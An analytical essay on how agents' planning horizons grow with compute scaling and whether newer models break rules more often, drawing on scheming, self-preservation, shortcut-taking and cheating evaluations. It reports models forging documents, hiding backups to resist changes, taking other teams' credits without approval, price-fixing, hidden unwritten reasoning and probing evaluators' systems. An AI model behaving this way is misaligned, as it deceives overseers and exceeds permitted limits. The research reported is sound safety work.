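In the simplest version, the model took whichever link looked best at that moment. Another version, beam search, kept several partial routes but still ranked them by how good each step looked. A third looked a short way ahead. The last, FLARE, simulated routes three steps deep, had a language model compare where they led, and used the results to score the first step of each. It then took one step and repeated the process.

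| Method | Took a tempting wrong first step | Recovered after its first error |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

The methods all performed equally well when the researchers forced them to take a correct first step, and all failed when forced to take the tempting wrong one. With FLARE, the small Llama model beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, which was working step by step, in five of six comparisons and trailed it by 0.1 points in the sixth.

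Wang and colleagues conclude that better reasoning alone can't produce planning, but their proof covers only agents that rank actions by a fixed step-by-step score. It correctly shows that such an agent can do arbitrarily badly in some environment. A model can also write "if I do this, then that will happen" in its chain of thought and choose accordingly, and training on whole tasks can teach it which early steps help later. One of the paper's results suggests that such training can work. In a simulated household, an agent with no lookahead succeeded in 61.3% of tasks and one that looked ahead using FLARE in 77.8%, but an agent that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning reached 77.4% without FLARE. The main experiments show that a model can reason well about each step and still plan badly, but they are weak evidence about current models because they used Llama and GPT-4o models,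 which are far behind those of late 2026.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, studied where agents fail as the same kind of task gets longer. They built families of tasks for websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot, and lengthened the tasks either by adding steps the agent could not skip or by joining several tasks together. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted more than 700 tasks, producing over 3,100 records.

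Success held up or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply at a point that differed between settings. The drop came after very few additions on web tasks, and after more on database and operating-system tasks. A constant failure rate would produce a gradual decline instead. An agent that gets through each part of a task 90% of the time would succeed at 90%, 81%, 73% and 66% of tasks with one, two, three and four parts. The sharp drop suggests that each further part becomes riskier as the record grows and earlier mistakes pile up. METR's shallow curve is consistent with this, because it averages over many different tasks, and success on each could drop sharply at a different point.

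Another language model sorted the failures by cause, and its labels agreed well with a human expert's on a sample of 40. Mistakes that arose as the agent worked, such as bad plans, misread instructions and errors carried forward, made up 72.5%. The remaining 27.5% came from limited memory, forgotten constraints and false assumptions. In one example, an agent was told not to modify sensitive system files and later deleted one, although the instruction was still in its context. Longer tasks can therefore lead to more rule-breaking that isn't strategic.

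*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* also argues that larger base models alone are unlikely to fix these problems, but it tested only two models of similar strength, which is too few to show that. On METR's original suite, Claude Sonnet 4 had a horizon of only 75 minutes, about a tenth of what Claude Opus 4.6 reached nine months later, so the sharp drop in performance may now come at longer tasks.

Business simulations come closer to testing strategy, because the agent must decide for itself what to do over months of simulated time. In Vending-Bench, published by Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs in 2025, a model runs a vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it misread a delivery date or forgot an order, and it seldom recovered. By February 2026, Andon Labs had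 reported that Claude Opus 4.6 made large profits in later versions of the simulation, partly by agreeing prices with competing agents and by promising a customer a refund that it never sent. Its prompt strongly encouraged such behaviour by telling it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so the result is mainly evidence of ability. The simulation also changed between the two reports, but the shift from forgotten orders to price-fixing is what one would expect if models had become better at pursuing a goal over a long period.

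### How much a model can plan without writing it down

Companies watch for bad plans partly by reading a model's chain of thought, which works only if the model has to write the plan out. Researchers have therefore estimated a separate time horizon for tasks that a model must answer immediately, with no written reasoning.

For GPT-5.5 the estimate was 3 minutes, with an interval from 50 seconds to about an hour. GPT-6 Astra is harder to place. It scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks in the suite, so for much of the range there were no failures from which to fit a curve. The figure depends heavily on how one deals with this:

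- Fitting the curve to the 31 short-answer benchmarks as they stand gives 2.5 hours.
- Adding ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would fail them completely, gives 19 minutes.
- Leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra's results hardly vary gives 9 minutes.

The researchers' best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. A critic replied that most of this estimate comes from assumptions built into the imaginary benchmarks, because the real data give no reason to think Astra would score zero on every task longer than two hours. The critic would say only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes. That is the safer reading, because Astra's ability is so uneven that a single number leaves out most of it. Its horizon on individual benchmarks ranged from 15 seconds on a type of number puzzle to 2.6 hours on a test of spotting sabotage from an agent's actions.

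The improvement over GPT-5.5 does not depend on the curve. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks. It scored 77% in competition mathematics, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5, and 85% on a set of open-ended questions about strategic scheming, compared with 36%. Ending the prompt with the numbers from 1 to 500, which add no content, raised Astra's mathematics score by a further 12 points, so some of the extra calculation evidently produces no text that a monitor could read.

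Fifteen minutes of human thought is enough to notice that a cost control is in the way and pick a harmless-looking action that gets around it, but probably not enough to plan a covert project lasting several days. An agent could try to assemble such a project from many short unwritten plans, but at each step it would have to either work out its hidden aim again from a record that monitors can also read or leave itself notes. It would also have to get nearly every step right, and even at an 80% success rate, Astra's horizon without written reasoning is only one or two minutes.

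## Which kinds of scaling lengthen plans, and how long each can continue

Whether METR's trend continues depends on four kinds of scale (pretraining compute, reinforcement-learning compute, the length of training tasks and the compute used while answering) and on outside aids such as memory and extra agents. These inputs differ in cost, and some are much closer to their limits than others.

### Pretraining compute

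The usual measure of what pretraining achieves is the loss, a penalty that shrinks as the model gives more probability to the text that actually comes next. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trace the standard findings to two studies. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that developers should increase model size and data at the same rate. The formula that Hoffmann's team fitted, known as the Chinchilla law, is

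loss = E + a / N^α + b / D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and E is the loss that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The other constants come from fitting the formula to many training runs. Training takes about 6 × N × D calculations, so a hundred times the compute allows ten times the weights and ten times the data. Hoffmann's team found α and β to be near 0.3, and at 0.3 this increase halves the avoidable part of the loss.

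The effect on planning is less clear. If an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at every step, halving its error rate doubles the length of task it can finish. So if mistakes fell in line with the avoidable loss, a hundredfold increase in compute would only double the time horizon. But according to *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, training compute and time horizons have both grown by a factor of three to four a year, so a hundredfold increase in compute came with a horizon about a hundred times longer. Better algorithms, data and scaffolds probably account for much of the difference. Small improvements in prediction may also remove an unusually large share of the mistakes that ruin a plan, but we can't tell from the trends alone how much each explanation contributes.

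Chess provides more controlled evidence. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, a lower pretraining loss predicted better results after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. A language model with a billion weights, trained on mathematical text, showed the same pattern. Pretraining therefore seems to make later training more effective, although these models are tiny compared with frontier ones.

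The main limit on scaling pretraining is the compute it requires. OpenAI increased pretraining compute about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. OpenAI then increased it another tenfold for GPT-4.5, which it later retired. Each further improvement of the same proportion requires about ten times as much compute as the previous model.

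### Reinforcement-learning compute

More reinforcement-learning compute allows a model to make more attempts at its training tasks, or longer ones. The best published curve comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to study training on mathematics problems. With C for reinforcement-learning compute, their formula is

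pass rate = R + (A − R) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R is the pass rate before this training, and A is the ceiling it would approach with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The table uses the 61% ceiling of the researchers' best recipe, an invented starting rate of 20%, and B = 1.

| Reinforcement-learning compute | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
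|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of M | 23.7% | |
| M | 40.5% | 16.8 points |
| 10 × M | 57.3% | 16.8 points |
| 100 × M | 60.6% | 3.3 points |

The first three rows alone could easily be mistaken for a straight line. The ceiling also depends on engineering choices. Computing the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, while changing the order of the training data mostly affected how fast the model approached it. An updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that a larger model matched the main 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

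Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of their largest run and correctly predicted the result at 100,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found that such forecasts held for about a doubling of compute in mathematics, but were less reliable for coding and planning. Companies have increased this compute tenfold between models, far more than the doubling these forecasts covered.

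Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind had more success extrapolating over a longer range in two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They compared agents using Elo, the chess rating system, and counted the agent with the higher score on each game level as the winner. Each tenfold increase in compute added 224 to 241 Elo points, enough to win nearly four in five contests against an agent with a tenth of the compute. This trend held over a hundredfold increase in compute, whereas average game score did not extrapolate well. But the best model size in Craftax did not rise steadily with compute, and the researchers argue against expecting scaling laws in every environment. A long software project requires many different skills and may lack a simple scaling law.

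The ceiling in the formula applies to one model and one set of training data, so a pass rate that levels off does not mean that time horizons have stopped growing. Developers can move on to harder tasks or start from a better pretrained model, but they can't keep increasing compute at the same speed.

### Why the speed-up since 2024 might be temporary

Reinforcement-learning compute could grow so quickly because it began as a small share of total training compute. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

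Suppose that pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1. Multiplying reinforcement learning by ten raises the total from 101 to 110. A second tenfold increase raises it to 200, still less than double the original total. A third raises it to 1,100, which is 5.5 times the previous total.

*How far can reasoning models scale*, published in 2025 by the research organisation Epoch AI, predicted that if the compute used for reinforcement learning kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the largest total training budgets within about a year and then slow to their growth rate of about fourfold a year. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* gives the underlying figures. Reinforcement-learning phases at the time used between 10²³ and 10²⁴ calculations, compared with more than 10²⁶ for all of Grok 3's training.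 At a tenfold increase every three to five months, that gap would close in roughly 6 to 15 months.

*METR Time Horizons* applies the argument to task length and predicts that growth in horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027, perhaps to the old rate of one doubling every seven months. Models would keep the gains they had already made. After two years of doubling every three and a half months, horizons would be about ten times longer than at the old rate, which would need two more years to reach the same length.

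The argument is stronger if reinforcement learning also gives poor returns. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published charts to estimate that matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in the compute used for answering takes a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. He concludes that further increases of that size will soon be impractical, and that most future gains from this training will require models to write much longer chains of thought. A chart in the essay's web version, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, shows o1's score rising from about 33% to 66% with a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning. That gain is large, but a company can afford a hundredfold increase only while the starting amount is small.

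Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on reinforcement-learning scaling and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. Several of Khatri and colleagues' changes to the training recipe raised the performance ceiling or reached it sooner, and such improvements would also make an estimate drawn from OpenAI's early models less reliable.

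Some progress has needed little extra compute. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, o1's large improvement over GPT-4o came from a new training method. Another such method could restart rapid growth after the early, rapid gains from reinforcement learning run out. *METR Time Horizons* adds that AI tools might speed up research enough to make growth accelerate. These are good reasons to doubt that a slowdown would last, but they don't help much in predicting its timing, because nobody knows when a new method will be invented.

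If Epoch AI's 2025 timing was right, the slowdown should have begun by now. Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, shows no clear sign of one. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year, compared with about 15 a year from April 2024 to the end of 2025. But commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% horizon seemed to return to its older, slower slope after o3, and growth on OpenAI's internal tasks was also much smaller at 80% than at 50%.

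The argument is convincing about compute but less so about time horizons. Once reinforcement learning takes up much of the total compute budget, it cannot keep growing much faster than that budget. Growth in time horizons may slow less, because it also depends on methods and on which tasks developers choose. It is reasonable to expect growth to slow somewhat by the end of 2027, especially in reliability, but not to stop.

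### Longer training tasks

A model trained only on ten-minute exercises has had little practice at recovering from a decision it made six hours earlier. Training on longer tasks should supply that practice, but it takes much more agent time. If each attempt gets a single score at the end, a ten-hour task takes sixty times as much agent time per score as a ten-minute task.

Each score is also less informative. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and only about 0.08 bits if the model succeeds 1% of the time. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that models learn less than one bit per 10,000 tokens from the longest chains of thought. A failing score also doesn't directly show which of several hundred actions caused the failure.

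Running attempts in parallel can shorten each round of training, but the rounds must still run in sequence because each builds on what the model learned in the last. Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 rounds, each with 512 problems and 16 attempts per problem. If an attempt took ten minutes, 200 rounds would take about 33 hours even with unlimited machines. With 12-hour attempts, they would take 100 days, with 8,192 agents running throughout. Khatri and colleagues reduced the waiting by starting new attempts before the previous update was complete, though the model then learns partly from attempts made by an older version of itself.

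A 2023 study by Hilton and colleagues found that lengthening a task changed how much compute an agent needed but not the exponent of the scaling relationship. If that also holds for language models, longer tasks need more compute by some factor, but extra compute should still improve performance at the same proportional rate.

#### Partial credit and shortened attempts

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 106 billion weights to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, which made ordinary reinforcement learning on whole tasks infeasible. They first fine-tuned the model on thousands of long records produced by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most were too long for the model to read at once, so the researchers cut them into overlapping pieces and kept the task description at the start of each.

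They then trained agents with reinforcement learning under time limits of two, four and six hours. When time ran out, another model scored the work against a detailed marking scheme, so an agent could earn partial credit without finishing.

| Stage of training | Average score on PaperBench |
|---|---|
| Basic fine-tuning | 38.63 |
| After fine-tuning on long records | 55.92 |
| After reinforcement learning with a 2-hour limit | 57.29 |
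| With a 4-hour limit | 58.65 |
| With a 6-hour limit | 62.59 |

Imitation produced more than two-thirds of the improvement and raised the average number of turns per attempt from 115 to 733. Reinforcement learning added 6.67 points, but the final model still scored lower than the model it had imitated, which scored 69.75. The longer time limits came in later stages, so the results can't fully separate the effect of longer attempts from that of more training.

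The skill carried over only weakly to other work. The final model solved 314 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, up from 304 after fine-tuning on long records. It also solved 8 of 48 difficult command-line tasks, up from 7, and 23 of 300 security tasks, up from 15. Larger gains would be likely if the ability to plan over many hours were one general skill, but the model may not have had enough reinforcement learning for them to appear.

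The Agents-A1 Team at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory makes a bolder claim for long records in *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026). The team trained Agents-A1, a 35-billion-parameter model, on records averaging 45,000 tokens, which included the agent's actions, their results and automatic checks. It also trained separate specialist models and then taught one model to imitate them all. Agents-A1 scored higher than two models with about a trillion parameters, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on five benchmarks. These included SEAL-0, a search test, where it scored 56.4, and a set of science-olympiad problems, where it scored 79.0.

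This is good evidence that a small model with the right training can match a much larger one on selected tasks. It is weaker evidence about the effect of length, because the team also changed the subject matter, the checks and the teaching method. Some of the benchmarks, such as the olympiad problems and an instruction-following test, also don't require a long series of actions.

Partial credit affects inclination as well as ability, because a forbidden shortcut is less attractive when honest but incomplete work earns something. But a model can satisfy any item in a marking scheme superficially. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, finds that researchers increasingly score individual steps because a single final result becomes less informative as tasks lengthen. It warns that if training and evaluation share assumptions about what counts as progress, their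 errors may coincide. A shortcut that wrongly earns credit in training could then earn it in evaluation too.

#### Adjusting the length during training

Allowing an agent more actions does not always improve its performance. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained agents with fixed limits on the number of actions per attempt. On AppWorld, where an agent works across simulated shopping, email and payment apps, the best-of-eight score of a 7-billion-weight model rose from about 17% with a limit of 10 actions to about 60% with a limit of 30. Raising the limit to 60 further increased the cost but did not improve the score.

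Their method sets the limit from the lengths of successful attempts:

next limit = 0.9 × current limit + 0.1 × (P + 10)

P is the length that 90% of recent successful attempts stay within. If the current limit is 50 actions and P is 22, the next limit is 48.2. If P stays at 22, the limit moves towards 32 over many rounds. If the agent begins to succeed at longer tasks, both P and the limit rise.

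This method reached an average success rate of 77.9% on AppWorld with a 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 67.5% for the best alternative schedule and 65.8% for a fixed limit of 50. It also reduced the tokens used per training step by up to 25%. For the smaller model, the advantage over the best alternative was only about two percentage points.

Both benchmarks capped attempts at 50 actions, and many of their tasks need fewer, so the plateau does not show a general limit to planning. The method uses successful attempts to estimate how much time an agent needs, so it would have nothing to learn from on a week-long project that the agent never completes. Developers would first have to give partial credit or provide easier versions of the project.

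### Compute used while answering

A model can use extra answering compute to write a longer chain of thought, take more actions or make several attempts. Longer reasoning gives it room to compare plans before choosing one. In the middle of a benchmark's range, Ord's estimate amounts to

score ≈ constant + s × log₁₀(answering compute) + (s / 2) × log₁₀(reinforcement-learning compute)

Here s is the gain from a tenfold increase in answering compute. This gain depends partly on reinforcement learning, because models acquire much of their ability to use a long chain of thought productively through that training. A model without it may gain little from more answering compute.

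Repeated attempts follow a simpler rule. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, sixteen attempts give an 81% chance of at least one success. Repetition helps only if the successful attempt can be identified and the failed ones do no lasting damage, as with a mathematical proof. Reinforcement learning can reduce the need for repetition. Cheng and colleagues found that it often raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On the BoxNet puzzle, however, training on mathematics raised both, from 3.8% to 9.9% for a single attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024. So reinforcement learning partly makes existing strategies more reliable, and sometimes makes very rare ones usable.

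Agents don't always benefit from a larger budget. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which an agent stopped improving after 100 tool calls, even when it was allowed more. Another study found that, at the same total compute, allowing an agent more actions helped more than letting it reason longer before each one. METR's test with budgets of up to $10,000 per run found that agents gained less from extra spending than people did.

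Long reasoning costs money every time someone uses the model, whereas a company pays for training once. If a task costs $2 in compute, a hundredfold increase would raise that to $200, which could be worth paying for a week of programming but not for answering an email. As prices fall, long reasoning will gradually become worthwhile for more jobs, so the compute spent on it can keep growing for valuable work even if it stalls elsewhere.

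### Memory and additional agents

A model's context is the text it can process at once. A model can still handle a task too long for its context if the scaffold summarises earlier work or stores notes. Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish context length, task length and memory persistence, because a system can improve on any one without the others. For example, a model with a very large context may start every new session with no record of the last one.

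Their survey reports that the same model can complete longer tasks with a better scaffold, and that the scaffold is often what limits task length. It also lists measuring how much the model and the scaffold each contribute as an unsolved problem. Repeated summarising can also lose instructions. If each summary has a 99% chance of preserving a particular instruction, the chance that it survives 50 summaries is about 61%. The lost instruction might be a forbidden goal or, just as easily, the rule that prohibited one.

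Several agents can shorten a project by dividing the work. If a fifth of the work has to happen in sequence, no number of agents can make the project more than five times faster. Agents can also check one another's work or copy one another's mistakes. Ord has asked how the powers of large groups of agents grow as more agents join, but no one has published a scaling curve comparable to the one for reinforcement learning. Any forecast therefore has a substantial gap, because developers can add agents without training a new model.

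### Chips, power and the pauses of 2026

All these inputs draw on the same supply of computing hardware. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to a 2026 Tom's Hardware article. Even with better chips each year, spending growth at that rate can't support tenfold increases every few months in an input that already uses a large share of the hardware. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that compute growth will slow after about 2030, when continuing it would cost trillions of dollars.

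Electricity supply limits how large a single site can grow. Colossus 2 was the largest operating data centre in Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, at about 946 megawatts. Ten times its computing power at the same efficiency would require about 9.5 gigawatts. More efficient chips and training across several sites would ease this limit, but building power stations and transmission lines takes years.

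Safety problems have also interrupted training. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for the deployment of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments. After another incident in September, OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

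If horizons double every four months, a two-week delay leaves them only about 8% shorter than they would otherwise have been. An open-ended pause could matter far more, particularly because these pauses affected reinforcement learning and work with tools, the parts of development most relevant to long tasks. The pauses also show that misbehaviour can slow the growth of ability, and forecasts based only on compute leave out this effect.

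### Which inputs matter most

The following ranking is a judgement about the next two years. No published experiment has varied all five inputs on the same model.

| Input | Rank for ability | Rank for inclination | Most important missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning compute | 1 | 1 | Scaling curves for tasks lasting many hours |
| Length of training tasks | 2 | 2 | A comparison that changes length alone |
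| Compute used while answering | 3 | 4 | Rates of rule-breaking at different reasoning budgets |
| Pretraining compute | 4 | 5 | Models of different sizes with identical later training |
| Memory and additional agents | 5 | 3 | How behaviour changes as memory or the number of agents grows |

Reinforcement learning ranks first for ability because it improves the model directly and makes the compute spent on answering more useful. The chess results suggest that everything later depends on pretraining, which ranks lower only because developers are likely to increase it more slowly. Memory and additional agents rank last because so little of their effect has been measured in published work, but they could deserve a much higher place.

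Reinforcement learning and longer tasks also rank first for their effect on a model's inclinations, because together they largely determine how much reward the model gets from shortcuts compared with honest work. Memory could let an unwanted goal persist between sessions, while extra reasoning mainly gives a model more opportunity to act on inclinations it already has. The evidence for every part of this second ranking is weaker, because the scaling studies measured task success and seldom recorded how the models achieved it.

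The most useful missing experiment would be to train two copies of one pretrained model with the same amount of reinforcement learning, one on ten-minute tasks and the other on ten-hour tasks. The scorers for both sets of tasks would need to miss the same share of shortcuts. Researchers could then compare the longest plans each copy completes and how often each breaks a rule when it could finish the task honestly.

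## Whether newer models show more instrumental behaviour in tests

Most scaling studies record only whether a model finished its task. To learn whether newer models also break rules more often, researchers put several models in the same situation and count how often each takes the forbidden step. They have published several such comparisons since December 2024, and the answer depends on the test.

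### Apollo's scheming tests

Apollo Research published a suite of scheming tests in December 2024 and ran it again in June 2025 on newer models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The baselines were one older model from each company: Claude Sonnet 3.6, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. On average, more capable models schemed more, both with and without a nudge in the prompt. But in several cases a more capable model schemed significantly more on some tasks and significantly less on others, so a different choice of tasks might have changed the average.

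The newer models also schemed more elaborately. In the most extreme transcript, the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 forged documents to make its assigned strategy look legally binding, hid backup copies of a model, and wrote programs meant to restore its settings if someone removed them. The plan would probably have failed even in the simulation, because the model set up part of it wrongly. Apollo Research concludes that more capable models in general pursue their goals more strategically. This fits the first view's claim about foresight, but the goals mostly came from the prompt, so it is weak evidence of what the models would do if the prompt gave them no goal.

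Apollo Research acknowledges that the suite also mixes ability with inclination. It originally expected a strong nudge to override a model's inclinations, but it now treats a rate above zero with the nudge only as proof of basic ability.

Removing the nudge only partly solves the problem, because the prompt usually still supplies a goal. The one task without a goal tests whether a model deliberately performs badly to stop researchers from removing some of its knowledge. Apollo Research considers this task the suite's only clean measure of inclination. The average rise across the suite could therefore come from greater ability, greater willingness or both. Training can also change these rates a lot, as the difference between the two versions of Opus 4 showed.

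### Fewer violations in realistic settings

In March 2026, Hopman and colleagues studied how often agents scheme in more realistic situations, covering self-preservation, acquiring resources and protecting their goals from change. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, agents schemed at low rates under realistic conditions, but the rates were highly sensitive to prompt wording that encouraged agents to act on their own initiative. The study was small, with at most a few dozen scenarios according to Ruan and colleagues. Because the rates depend so much on wording, a small change to the prompt between two rounds of testing could be mistaken for a change in the models.

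### Deciding whether to be replaced

A month later, *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models for self-preservation without asking them whether they wanted to survive. Each model was given 1,000 invented cases and had to decide whether to replace one AI system with another that scored up to five percentage points higher on standard benchmarks. It decided each case twice, once in the role of the current system and once as the proposed replacement. The benchmark scores were the same both times, so a consistent model should have made the same recommendation.

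The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which a model recommended whichever system it was playing. A model that answered at random would do this 25% of the time and would recommend against its own role another 25% of the time. The researchers found that models very rarely recommended against their own role, so chance explains little of the result. The table shows six of the models, ordered by their scores on the GPQA science questions.

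| Model | GPQA score | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | 35.4% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 68.6% | 31.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | 85.6% | 20.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 85.7% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 90.3% | 61.3% |

The rate fell from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then tripled in GPT-5.2. Grok 4 Fast and GPT-5.1 had almost the same GPQA score but very different rates. Across all 23 models, the correlation between GPQA score and the rate is about −0.2, which is too small to distinguish from zero with so few models.

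Size doesn't seem to raise the rate either. In the full results, the larger model had the lower rate in five of the six same-family pairs. In the Llama pair, the rate was 66% at 8 billion weights and 29% at 70 billion, although the larger model was also a later version. For Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, the difference was within the normal variation between runs.

More reasoning lowered the rate in every comparison that Migliarini and colleagues made. The smaller gpt-oss model's rate fell from 70% with low reasoning effort to 38% with high effort. Switching off reasoning in Qwen3-8B raised its rate from 42% to 86%. This is some evidence against the worry that longer reasoning mainly helps models act on bad inclinations, though these models only recommended actions and could not take them.

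The test may also measure loyalty to a role more than self-preservation. A model playing the replacement has nothing to preserve, so arguing for its own installation is more like advocacy. Models playing the current system often invented switching costs, then dismissed the same costs when playing the replacement. They did this most when the two systems' scores were close, as an advocate with a weak case would. The differences between models are real, but they may do little to predict whether an agent would interfere with an actual shutdown.

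### Shortcuts in ordinary computer work

The shortcut tests that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues published in May 2026 record models' actions rather than their self-reports. Each of the seven tasks is a small operational problem on a simulated computer. In one, a cloud service is about to run over budget, and the agent can request an extension or take credits from another team without approval. A program then checks the state of the computer to determine whether the agent took the shortcut.

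Ten models attempted each task three times under each of eight conditions, for 168 runs per model. They took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs. Two Google models accounted for 57 of those cases, with 29 from Gemini 3 Flash and 28 from the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other eight models together took it in 29 of 1,344 runs, about 2%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. Three tasks, including the one about the cloud budget, produced 73 of the 86 cases.

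The eight conditions show which features of the situation mattered:

| Change to the situation | Effect on how often models took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Blocking the approved route | +15.7 points |
| Permitting the shortcut | +6.2 points |
| Making the policy vague | +4.8 points |
| Making a permitted shortcut useless | −7.6 points |
| Describing success as critical | No comparable increase |

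Each condition had 210 runs, so blocking the approved route added 33 cases. The models usually tried the approved route first and took the shortcut only after that failed. In the blocked version of the budget task, GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, transferred the other team's credits and noted that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

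The increase from permitting the shortcut accounts for at least 13 of the 86 cases. The policy allowed what the agent did in those cases, so the true rate of rule-breaking is lower than the headline figure of 5%.

The zeros for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 also don't prove that these models never take the shortcut. A model that took it 2% of the time would have about a 3% chance of never taking it in 168 runs. In the blocked condition, which mattered most, each model had only 21 runs, so even a model that took the shortcut 13% of the time there would have about a 5% chance of showing none.

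A small follow-up experiment tested how easily instructions could reduce the behaviour. With the approved route blocked on the three worst tasks, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report obstacles, a more specific rule in the prompt and an official way to report the obstacle each cut this to 4. The more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was no less likely to take the shortcut at first, but the reminder cut its count from 7 of 9 runs to none, while Gemini 3 Flash's fell only from 6 to 4.

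All ten models were recent, so these results are better evidence of differences between companies than of change over time. They fit the second view, since capable models from different companies behaved very differently in identical situations.

### Cheating in cybersecurity tests

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a comparison that included successive OpenAI models. The models had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system by attacking permitted targets. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as acting outside the task's scope, or breaking an explicit rule, to reach a goal by an unintended route. Examples range from searching the internet for a solution to attacking the computer running the test. No prompt told the models to cheat.

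The rates come from *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) and are based on 475 runs per model. The margins in the table are approximate 95% intervals, calculated from those rates as if every run were independent, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | ±3.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | ±2.9 points |
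| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | ±3.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | ±2.6 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | ±2.4 points |

The differences between the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two companies is clearer, with a combined cheating rate of 12.7% for OpenAI's models and 8.4% for Anthropic's. AISI found no clear trend with capability within either company and concluded that training methods substantially affect how often a model cheats.

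The overall cheating rate could still stay flat while models' inclination to cheat changed. Suppose one model gets stuck on 40% of tasks and cheats on 30% of those, while a better model gets stuck on 20% and cheats on 60% of those. Both cheat in 12% of runs, but the better model is twice as likely to cheat once it is stuck. The effect of blocking the approved route suggests that this distinction matters. So does a cybersecurity task that AISI accidentally made impossible, in which a model persisted until it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. The attempt did no damage but triggered a security alert. Publishing a separate cheating rate for runs in which the honest approach had failed would help to show whether the inclination had changed.

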